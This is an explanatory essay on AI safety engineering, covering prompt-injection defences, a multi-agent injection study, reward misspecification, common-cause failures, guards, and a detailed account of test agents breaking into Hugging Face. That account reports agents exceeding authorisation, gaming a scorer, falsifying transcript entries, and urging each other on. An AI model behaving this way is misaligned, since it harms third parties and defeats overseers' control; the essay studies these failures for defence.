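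Developers can train a model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a document. They can also add classifiers, separate models that check the input for attacks or the output for harmful content. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that a pair of classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and increased computing use by about 24%. Those attacks tried to extract dangerous information, so the rates may not hold for instructions hidden in a letter.

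Even at a 4.4% success rate, an attacker making 50 independent attempts would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one through. Attackers who study a defence and adapt to it can defeat most defences that depend on a model recognising bad text. David C is especially wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways. He still recommends making attacks harder and logging failed actions, since an attacker will probably need several tries.

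#### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

A stronger approach lets the model read untrusted text but prevents that text from changing the steps the system follows. Suppose a doctor asks the hospital's system to summarise a letter and save the summary in the patient's file. In a design called CaMeL, one model receives only the doctor's request and writes a short program to read the letter, summarise it and save the summary. A second model reads the letter and writes the summary, but cannot use tools. If the letter contains an order to email the file to a stranger, the system doesn't send it, because the program has no step for sending email. Separate software runs the program and can also check each action against a security policy.

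The protection can fail when several such systems work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a group of three AI agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent copied the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the data to the outside address.

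Their remedy is to pass instructions and untrusted text between agents through separate channels, much as the telephone companies did. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected individually, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The agents completed fewer tasks as a result, although the drop was small for the strongest models. The 0.2% can't be treated as a random failure rate, which would fall within SIL 2 for a safety function that rarely has to act, because an attacker who finds the one message in 500 that works can send it again.

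This kind of design protects which actions the system takes better than it protects their content. If the letter gives the wrong weight, the summary will repeat it, and the doctor may prescribe the wrong dose. The design also suits office work better than driving, because a taxi's actions have to depend on what it sees on the street, so it can't plan them all in advance.

#### Rules outside the model

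The most dependable defence is to enforce the important rules somewhere the model can't change them. The hospital's pharmacy software could reject any prescription for certain drugs unless the laboratory had recorded a kidney test in the past month. Then, even if the letter led the model to prescribe one of those drugs without a recent test, the patient wouldn't receive it. In the taxi, a separate brake controller with its own laser rangefinder could stop the car for an obstacle, however the model interpreted a sign.

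Banks already set limits and raise alarms that work even when a well-trained teller is fooled, as Collective Intelligence Project's *The AI Safety Paradox* points out. Kasneci and Kasneci would let the model propose actions but have something else authorise them. Low-risk actions could go ahead automatically, medium-risk ones would need a person's confirmation, and high-risk ones would need an independent check. David C passes on the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. While reading a letter from the clinic, the hospital's model could do only what the clinic may do.

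Fixed rules have drawbacks. A patient in an emergency may need the drug before anyone can test their kidneys, so a doctor must be able to override the pharmacy software from their own account rather than by asking the model. An attacker can try to exploit every such exception. Doctors who override the rule ten times a day will also stop thinking about it.

Many rules are too vague to enforce this way. Software can check whether a kidney test exists, but not whether a summary leaves out the one symptom that mattered. For tasks like that, the hospital still depends on a model whose behavior a letter might change, and on a doctor having time to read the letter. David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

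## Harm from a system with none of the four failures

Suppose the taxi company trains its model by awarding one point for each trip that ends on time and deducting ten for each collision. The model learns that squeezing past cyclists gets one more trip in five to end on time and leads to a collision only once in 1,000 trips. Squeezing past gains an average of 0.2 points per trip and loses 0.01, so the model does it. Some cyclists swerve into the kerb and fall without being hit, and the model loses no points for that. The model judges gaps to the centimetre, the computer works, and nobody has broken in or tampered with the training. None of the four failures has occurred, yet people get hurt because the company specified the goal badly.

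A system can also learn the wrong goal from a sound specification. Suppose the company rewards its driving model for reaching the door the passenger asked for, but every door in the training data has a taxi rank beside it. The model may learn to drive to taxi ranks instead. In a new district, it would then drive skilfully to a rank on the wrong side of a six-lane road. Both cases are misalignment, since no attacker planted the unintended goal.

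People respond similarly to badly chosen targets. Leech and colleagues describe a British target for hospitals to see all emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Hospitals kept ambulances waiting outside so that the clock would start later. They also describe a robot that OpenAI trained in 2017 to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched from one fixed viewpoint. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. Developers can add detail to the goal, but each addition may close only one loophole. If the taxi has to leave cyclists 1.5 metres of space, it might drive on the wrong side of the road to do so.

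### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but intended to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

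METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened, based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board that other agents had improvised, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. The breach did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

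Many of these agents had tasks with no legitimate solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon found a shortcut to the flags, but they had read that the scorer would also check how they obtained the flags. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face.

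METR used AI to classify the motives that 100 agents expressed in their written reasoning when they joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
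| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR's analysis labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. The analysis relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR's staff did not check the labels in detail. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass the test without doing the task as intended.

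The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

METR found that agents often wrote that they were going beyond the task, and it saw none conclude that the attack was an intended part of the task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Before METR published its findings, Fortune (2026) had suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating. Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, although a few refused to take part. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

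OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to training. One agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original and copied it. It received a reward, which reinforced the cheating. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during the training that led to the research model. The company wanted agents to solve tasks as intended, but it had sometimes rewarded them for meeting the scoring criteria by other means.

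For Hugging Face, the breach was an intrusion. For OpenAI it was misalignment, since no outsider controlled the agents.

### Did the agents indoctrinate one another?

OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the four patterns of misalignment that contributed to the breach. In one case, an agent aiming to run code on Hugging Face's systems wrote that it should not harm them without authorisation, and paused. Another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

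That exchange fits the definition of indoctrination because a message changed the rule the agent was following, and the sender had no authority to change that rule. The sender was a machine rather than a human attacker, but it wrote the message to make the other agent act.

Agents could also restrain each other through messages. One agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed the idea because it would be social engineering, manipulating a person to get into a system. The first agent accepted the veto.

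The overall effect of the messages is harder to determine. Of 533 agents that were already on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. They might have taken the same opportunity without any encouragement, because nearly all of them were copies of one model and many were already trying to cheat on impossible tasks. An experiment could test this by giving agents the same opportunity with and without the messages urging them on, but METR had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated.

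OpenAI trains some agents to divide up work and communicate, and believes the unauthorised communication grew out of this training. An agent may therefore have mistaken another agent's request for a legitimate instruction. Most likely, training produced the tendency to cheat, while the messages spread ways to do it and overcame some agents' reluctance. Operators should treat a message from another agent as cautiously as one from an unknown sender, even if both agents run on the same model.

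### A fifth failure or a kind of incompetence?

Some would call misalignment incompetence at grasping what people want. On this view, a taxi that heads for the nearest rank hasn't learned its job and needs more varied training. Leech and colleagues support this view by describing alignment as a kind of robustness problem, since a system has to apply the intended goal correctly in new situations. But they also separate the harm done by incompetent systems from the problem of aligning competent ones.

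The breach is a strong reason to treat misalignment as a fifth failure. Many agents correctly wrote down what the task allowed and then did something else, so a better understanding of the task would probably not have stopped them. Replaying the inputs would not distinguish misalignment from incompetence, because the model would repeat its choice in either case. Investigators could instead test whether the system can work out what its makers wanted. The failure is misalignment if it can but acts otherwise, and incompetence if it can't. The robot hand is a borderline case, because it had no way to represent what people wanted beyond the feedback they gave.

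If misalignment is only incompetence, a more capable model should have a larger safety margin, but if it is a separate failure, greater capability can also increase the load, because the system finds more ways to pursue the wrong goal.

Suppose an old model makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 tasks and finds a harmful shortcut in another five. A new model makes five mistakes but finds 40 shortcuts. If both models take every shortcut they find, the number of harmful results rises from 25 to 45. The new model is safer than the old one only if it takes fewer than half of the shortcuts it finds.

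OpenAI has observed that its models cheat in more complex ways as they become more capable, but they don't necessarily cheat more often. In tests after the breach, adding ChatGPT's standing instructions and the software that normally surrounds the model could reduce the models' tendency to break into computer infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If that held for the 700 attackers, about seven would remain. But in July one agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others, so seven could still be too many.

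An operator who installs a more capable model should therefore strengthen its restraints, and should not treat a higher test score as added protection against misalignment. Good behaviour in tests is also limited evidence of alignment, because, as Leech and colleagues warn, a system could learn to detect monitoring and hide its undesirable behaviour. Agents in the breach falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined. Those entries were small trials, and the agents seemed to be trying to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people, but an operator still needs records that the agents can't alter.

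### Accidents in which no part fails

Suppose two self-driving taxis pull over on opposite sides of a street six metres wide to let an ambulance through. Each taxi is 1.9 metres wide. One taxi alone would leave a gap of 4.1 metres, but the two together leave 2.2 metres, and the ambulance needs 2.5. Both taxis drive competently and as their makers intended, so even a fifth category for misalignment would not cover this case.

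NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software switched off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The landing legs jolted as they unfolded, and their sensors sent a brief signal, as engineers knew they might. The software treated this signal as a touchdown. The legs and sensors behaved normally, and the software followed its instructions.

Systems engineers can find such problems with a method called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which can be a person, a computer or an organisation, uses information from sensors to keep a process within safe limits. Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Then they map who or what controls each part of the system and ask how each command could become dangerous. For the taxis, they would ask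 what happens if several cars pull over at once, which repeated tests of a single car would not reveal.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply this method to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They argue that systems containing AI can create risk even when every component behaves as intended, and that traditional hazard analysis may miss this. An engineer could fairly say that the overall design failed in both examples, which would be a design fault in the terms of Avižienis and colleagues. That fault lies in how the parts fit together, so checking the AI for each kind of failure would not find it.

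Barrett and colleagues concentrate on a simple control system and do not try to solve alignment. They leave for later work both groups of AI agents and systems that have no single controller, so their framework does not yet fully cover a case like the Hugging Face breach.

### Harm that begins with the operator

An operator can also cause harm with an AI that does exactly what the operator wants. If the taxi company orders its cars to pass cyclists at a distance of 50 centimetres to save time, and the cars obey, the model has neither failed at its task nor pursued an unintended goal. The order is not indoctrination either, because the company has the authority to set the rule. Only people who can overrule the company, such as regulators, can provide a safety margin against this kind of harm.

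More often, an organisation's decisions allow a technical failure to do harm. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. By 4 July, the agents had overloaded an internal service. OpenAI repaired it, then restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders of the response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. The attack on Hugging Face's systems began four days after the restart, and OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

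Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. In control terms, the sensor worked in June, but the people who received its signal could have stopped the run and did not. OpenAI also had not used its monitors of agents' reasoning on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but an alert would have helped only if the team had then stopped the agents.

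OpenAI paused some of its training and changed its rules for responding to alerts. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default from June, when the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Thirty minutes may be quick enough for some research tests, but a moving taxi needs a much faster response.

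## Failures with a shared cause, and designs that contain them

A moving taxi can't wait for staff to decide whether an alarm is genuine, so it needs its own safeguards on board. Its maker might install two stop-sign detectors that each recognise 99.9% of signs, and make the car stop if either one reports a sign. If the detectors fail independently, both miss the same sign with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or once in a million signs. But low sun can blind two cameras at once, and two models trained on the same photographs may both miss a faded sign. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single cause disables several safeguards that were meant to be independent.

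### The arithmetic of a shared cause

The usual way to allow for common causes is the beta-factor model. Let p be the probability that one detector misses a sign, and let β (beta) be the share of those misses whose cause affects both detectors. A shared cause makes both miss with probability βp. Each detector's other misses have probability (1 − β)p. Because these are independent, they coincide with probability ((1 − β)p)². Adding the two gives

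P(both miss) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, this is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, so the pair misses about one sign in 10,000. That is about a hundred times as often as two independent detectors would, even though nine out of ten of each detector's misses have separate causes.

| Arrangement | Signs missed by every detector |
|---|---|
| Two detectors, no shared causes | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two detectors, 10% shared causes | 1 in 9,900 |
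| Three detectors, 10% of causes shared by all | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two detectors, 1% shared causes | 1 in 91,000 |
| Two detectors, each ten times more reliable, 10% shared causes | 1 in 100,000 |

A third detector hardly helps, since the shared cause disables it too. Cutting the proportion of failures that have a shared cause from 10% to 1% helps almost as much as making each detector ten times more reliable. It may also be cheaper, for example if the maker replaces one camera with a map that marks the signs.

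For hardware, engineers estimate β with checklists that cover, for instance, whether two channels share a cable duct or a maintenance team. Trained models can fail together without sharing any part. Suppose 1% of stop signs are hard to see, and each detector misses 10% of those and none of the others. Each then misses 0.1% of all signs, as before. Even if their errors on the hard signs are independent, both detectors miss 1% of the hard signs, which is one in 10,000 of all signs.

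### How often different models make the same mistake

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programmers working separately make different mistakes. They had 27 programmers write the same program independently and ran every version on a million test cases. More than one version failed in 1,255 of the cases, far more than independent failures would have produced.

Language models share errors too. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options to choose from, random wrong guesses would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had made them, so a designer who combines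 the two best models on the market is likely to get less protection than if their errors were independent.

A design that compares two answers and stops when they differ would catch only 40% of double errors, because in the other 60% both models give the same wrong answer. That 60% is not a value for β, which depends on how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. To find β for the stop-sign detectors, the maker would have to test them together on real signs. If the rate of double misses is one in 10,000, the maker needs about 100,000 signs to see ten double misses. To confirm a rate of one in a million, it needs about ten million signs.

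Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, accept that a group of different vision models is generally more reliable than its individual members, but doubt that anyone can show how much more reliable a particular group is. Testers can get modest confidence that two models fail independently, and can find signs that they don't, but confirming independence at the level a critical system needs would take an infeasible number of tests. Testers also keep finding new difficult cases, however many they collect.

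### A fleet of copies

Copies of one model share all its flaws, and often the same control room and passwords. In a hypothetical region, human drivers would cause 500 serious crashes a year, while a driverless fleet doing the same driving causes 100. Each year there is also a 1% chance that someone hacks the fleet and causes 1,000 more crashes.

The expected total is 100 + 0.01 × 1,000, or 110 crashes a year, which is 390 fewer than with human drivers. The yearly chance of a breach would have to reach 40% for the two averages to be equal. But a year with a breach has 1,100 crashes, more than twice the human total, and the chance of at least one such year in 20 is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰).

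As with the trains that ran closer together, a system can have a good average safety record but a much worse worst case. Human drivers also crash more in some years than in others, but nobody can use a single password to make thousands of them crash on the same evening. If the 1,000 crashes happened within an hour, hospitals would run out of surgeons and beds, and more of the injured would die than if the crashes were spread over a year.

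The operator could divide the fleet into ten groups with separate keys and control rooms. If an intruder has a 1% chance each year of breaching any given group, and each breach causes 100 crashes, the expected total is still 110 crashes a year. A breach now happens in nearly one year in ten, but it usually brings that year's total to 200 crashes rather than 1,100. This only works if the groups are separate. If all ten use the same login service, an intruder who takes over that service controls the whole fleet.

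### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask the company's remote staff to confirm that they may go. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

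City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. In its summary of a public hearing, *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority instead mentions over 1,500 stalled taxis. That is probably a count of stops, since Waymo had just over 800 cars in the whole Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*.

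People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. The SFCTA summary adds that at least three taxis hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. about a taxi in the way of a fire engine. The company paused its service at 6 p.m.

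The common cause was the queue for human help, which Waymo had provided as a safeguard. No car had broken down, and nobody had attacked the fleet or changed its rules. This was a case of incompetence, because the service as a whole could not cope with thousands of dark signals. No test of a single car would have found the problem, since one taxi could usually cope with one dark signal.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals. That is partly fair, since human drivers got stuck too, but a driver who hears a siren can back out of the way without asking anyone. Cyprus Mail quotes Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that regulators should now require proof that the taxis can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety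 agency, wants regulators to require backup remote operations for such emergencies. An earthquake would be a harder test than the outage because it could also cut the radio links the taxis use to request help.

### Layers, guards and limits

Nobody can list every shared cause in advance, so engineers also use designs that limit the harm whatever the cause. Layered defences, also called defence in depth, put several safeguards between a fault and an accident. Safety engineers picture the safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, so an accident happens only when the holes line up.

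Nuclear power stations have three such layers. An operational system runs the plant efficiently. If the plant approaches the edge of its safe range, a limitation system brings it back while it keeps running. If that fails, a much simpler shutdown system stops the reactor. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that only the shutdown system has to meet the plant's full safety target. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive.

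A related rule in civil aviation is that no single fault may lead to a catastrophic failure. In 2024, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* found no mention of layered defences, or defence in depth, in any of the company or government frameworks for AI safety it examined. The frameworks relied on weaker methods, such as having testers attack a model and then retraining it. This has since begun to change. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) cites documents in which Google DeepMind and OpenAI adopt defence in depth.

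#### Guards

A guard is a simpler, separately checked component that blocks or overrides unsafe actions of the AI. It only has to determine whether an action is safe, not which action is best. If a drone must stay within a block of airspace, an ordinary navigation system can track its position, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back at the border. Neither needs AI, so engineers can check both with established methods. Nuclear engineers do something similar when they set limits on pressure, temperature and flow instead of measuring everything in the core.

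A very simple guard also avoids the trouble with the two detectors. Suppose the AI issues a dangerous command on one trip in 1,000, and engineers have checked the guard thoroughly enough to put the chance of any design fault at one in 1,000. A faultless guard stops every dangerous command of the kind it covers, so an accident requires both a dangerous command and a faulty guard. Whether the guard has a fault doesn't depend on which street the taxi is in, so we can multiply the two probabilities, which gives at most one in a million per trip. Bloomfield and Rushby call such guards "possibly perfect" and note that they allow very strong safety claims. The calculation leaves out broken wires, intruders, and any hazard the designers overlooked.

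#### A simple controller in reserve

A system that has to keep moving needs a safe fallback as well as a way to block actions. If every command to a drone is blocked, the drone falls, so a simple controller must be able to take over from the complex one and land it.

The simple controller must take over while it can still prevent an accident. For example, a taxi travelling at 50 km/h needs about 17 metres to stop if its brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and then decelerate it at 7 m/s². A backup that can only brake must therefore act before an obstacle is closer than that. On a wet road with half the grip, the taxi needs about 30 metres. Always assuming a wet road avoids collisions in the rain that a dry-road setting would cause, but the backup will then sometimes brake on a dry road when the AI had the situation under control.

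#### Limits on speed, dose and place

A hospital can fit an infusion pump with a part that physically limits delivery to 5 milligrams an hour. If the AI sets the rate to 50, the patient gets 5, whether the cause was a flipped bit, a forged letter or a stolen password. The limit can't correct a wrong dose below 5, including no dose at all. A patient who needs 8 would have to get it with the help of another pump or a nurse.

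Operators and regulators can limit where a whole fleet drives. In November 2026, California's motor vehicle department ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Barmann (2026) reports in *Monday Morning Headlines* that Waymo paused all its service in San Francisco later that month because of approaching storms. Its taxis had held up traffic during floods the week before. Restricting every car makes sense when they all have the same weakness, but a citywide pause removes all of those taxis at once, in weather when few people want to walk.

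How well these designs work depends on what has gone wrong.

| Design | Incompetence | Hardware failure | Intrusion | Indoctrination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered defences | If the layers find different cases hard | If they share no power, wiring or sensors | If an attacker must defeat each one separately | If they don't learn from or read the same material |
| Guard without AI | For the hazards it checks | If it has its own sensors and power | If the intruder can't reach it | Yes, for the hazards it checks |
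| Simple backup controller | If it takes over early enough | If it has its own sensors and power | If it is isolated from the main system | If something other than the AI triggers the takeover |
| Limit on speed or dose | Reduces the harm | Reduces the harm, unless the limiter breaks | Only if nobody can change it remotely | Reduces the harm |

Intrusion is the hardest case for all four designs, because an intruder can look for the safeguard and switch it off first, as happened at the Saudi plant. A misaligned system might do the same if it can reach the safeguard. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for ways to fool the component that checked their work.

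### Guards that need AI to see

A drone's guard needs only the drone's position, but a taxi's guard needs the positions of pedestrians, whom no conventional program can recognise reliably. Some proposed guards for cars check every planned manoeuvre against strict rules about distance and speed, but rely on the same vision model as the rest of the car. If that model misses a pedestrian, the guard won't detect her either and will approve a path that would hit her.

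One alternative is a guard without AI, such as a radar that triggers the brakes when something is close ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby list several drawbacks. Collisions with something ahead are only one kind of accident, and an American study sorted human drivers' crashes into 37 kinds. Tests by the American Automobile Association found that automatic brakes on today's cars helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not against side collisions at intersections. Automatic brakes also don't keep a taxi from stopping in front of a fire engine. And since hard braking is unpleasant and sometimes dangerous, the AI has to avoid safe manoeuvres that would set off the brakes.

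Designers therefore have to choose between trustworthy guards that passengers may not tolerate and guards that drive smoothly but may fail in the same situations as the AI. Bloomfield and Rushby propose several ways to combine the two.

One way to make shared errors rarer is to give the guard its own sensors, or at least a different vision model with an easier job. To predict where people will go, the main system has to tell cyclists from pedestrians and notice where each is looking. The guard could treat both as unidentified objects and keep the car well away from them. This should help, but some scenes are difficult for any model. In 2023, a car with a human driver threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi, which ran her over and dragged her for several metres. Two different vision models could both fail in that situation, because neither is likely to have seen anything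 like it in training.

The main proposal copies the nuclear power station's three layers. One AI system drives, a second monitors only for safety, and a conventional emergency brake acts last. For example, the main system might recognise a cardboard box in the road and plan to drive over it. Without the safety system, the emergency brake would detect an unknown obstacle and stop the car abruptly. The safety system would also detect an unknown obstacle, but early enough to change lanes instead.

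The argument for this design holds even if the second AI system isn't highly reliable. If the car would otherwise brake hard once every 1,000 kilometres, and the second system prevents 95% of those stops, it will brake hard only once every 20,000 kilometres, which passengers might accept. If the second system fails, the ride gets worse but the emergency brake still works. This argument seems right for the hazards the brake covers, but the brake doesn't cover a side collision at an intersection, where the car still depends on two AI systems that may share a blind spot.

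To close such gaps, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several emergency guards, each for a narrow set of conditions. In slow traffic, a forward radar and the brakes may be enough. On a motorway, the guard could use longer-range cameras, without AI, and slow the car gradually. Another component would detect which conditions apply and choose the guard. This component would have to be very reliable, though telling a motorway from a traffic jam is much easier than recognising everything on a street.

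They also describe a vision system that continually predicts what its sensors should report next and treats a large error as a warning. If a van that the taxi has been following disappears, a conventional system might simply delete it. The predicting system would slow down until it found an explanation, such as a white lorry it can't make out against the clouds. This lets the car check its own picture of the street, but nobody yet knows how to prove that such a system works well enough.

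Changing the task is sometimes easier. A driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track does not have to recognise pedestrians, so a conventional guard can completely prevent it from leaving its route. A city can build such a track for an airport shuttle but not for a taxi service.

### Shared failures among alignment techniques

A guard can't check for every way a capable model might pursue the wrong goal, so developers also try to train models to behave well. No single technique is reliable enough, and many developers plan to use several. Dung and Mai ask whether these techniques would fail together. If ten techniques each fail independently with probability 0.1, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, that probability is 0.1, the same as for one technique, and the other nine add no protection.

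They consider seven techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them:

- developers are unwilling to accept the technique's cost, including any loss of performance
- AI abilities become extreme or grow in sudden jumps
- models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned
- models collude with one another
- something sets off emergent misalignment
- judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it
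- what a model learns in alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Training favours answers that people rate highly | All except cost and collusion |
| AI feedback | Another model rates the answers by written principles | All except cost |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | All except cost |
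| Debate | Two models argue in front of a human judge | All except pretence; cost is unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and change patterns inside the model | Pretence and dangerous carry-over |
| Scientist AI | The model explains and predicts but does not act | Cost; extreme abilities and collusion are unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides tasks among weaker AIs, whose combined skill trains a stronger one | Cost and dangerous carry-over |

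The first three techniques are cheap to add to today's models, but they have most of the same weaknesses, so using all three protects much less than using three techniques with separate weaknesses would. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses, but they are so expensive that competing companies may not use them. Dangerous carry-over may cause six of the seven techniques to fail.

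Dung and Mai see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because at least one of the two withstands every condition except dangerous carry-over. But that protection holds only if the conditions occur one at a time. If models both pretend to be aligned and collude, both techniques fail, representation engineering because of the pretence and debate because of the collusion. Pretence and collusion could easily occur together, since models that deceive their developers may also help each other do it.

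The analysis, which its two researchers call exploratory, rests on their judgement rather than on measured failures. Their table and text disagree in places. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as not prone to pretence or collusion, while the text says it may be prone to both. The marks show whether a condition might defeat a technique but not how likely that is, so nobody can calculate a β from them. The study also leaves out monitoring, which developers could add to any of the seven techniques.

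Still, its main advice follows from the arithmetic. Suppose a developer already has a technique that fails in 10% of cases and can add one more. Technique A fails in 5% of cases, but only where the first technique also fails, so the two fail together in 5% of cases. Technique B fails in 20% of cases, independently of the first, so the two fail together in only 2%. B is therefore the better choice, even though it fails four times as often as A.

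### Do more safeguards cause more accidents?

Every safeguard adds another part that can fail. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will inevitably have accidents that their operators can't understand as they happen. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) apply the theory to AI and expect more such accidents as AI makes systems harder to understand.

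Extra safeguards can make both problems worse. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, conflicting readings from two pressure gauges confused the operators. Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineers who add a fire suppression system must then ask what happens if it fails, and that guards can also introduce failures of their own. In San Francisco, the confirmation requests coupled hundreds of separate cars to one group of staff.

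Under Perrow's theory, dividing the fleet into ten groups also has a drawback. It loosens the coupling that central control creates, but it makes the system more complex. With ten control rooms and ten software versions, the operator has ten times as much to test, and a taxi from one group may meet a taxi from another that behaves in ways its software doesn't predict.

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations have replied to Perrow. These organisations run complex and dangerous systems for long periods without major accidents. They put safety ahead of other goals, train continually, often with simulators, and keep spare equipment and staff. They also combine central and local control, which Perrow treated as alternatives. Everyone shares the same goals and safety culture, but the people closest to a problem can decide what to do about it.

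Williams and Yampolskiy describe how Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two views by looking at how organisations change over time. An accident that is bound to happen eventually may not matter if the expected wait is longer than the life of the plant. But a good safety record makes people complacent, and they gradually depart from written procedures to save effort. This does little harm while each part of the system can work more or less alone. When an emergency suddenly requires all the parts to work closely together, the staff are no longer prepared.

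Something like this may have happened in San Francisco. According to Cyprus Mail, Waymo said that its confirmation process dated from its early deployment, when it presumably had far fewer cars. A rule that suited a small fleet stayed in force as the fleet grew, and nobody had a reason to question it on ordinary days. Unlike the staff in the theory, who drifted from their procedure, the taxis kept following theirs exactly after it had stopped being suitable. A high-reliability organisation would try to discover this problem in advance, for example by simulating a blackout with the whole fleet and the usual number of staff.

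A safeguard is worth adding only if it prevents more harm than it causes, and the two can be close. Suppose an emergency brake prevents 16 collisions with pedestrians a year but also brakes needlessly 10,000 times, and one needless stop in 1,000 leads to a rear-end collision. The brake causes 10 collisions a year, but it is probably still worth having, since a pedestrian is usually hurt worse than someone in a car. If it braked needlessly 50,000 times, it would cause 50 collisions, and its benefit would be much less clear.

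Perrow's objection is strongest against complex safeguards, such as a second AI model that monitors the first, and weakest against simple ones. A part that keeps a taxi below 50 km/h can break, but it interacts with little else, and engineers can list its possible failures on one page. When a simple limit and a second AI model would prevent about the same amount of harm, the operator should choose the limit.

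## Showing that the new system is safer than the old one

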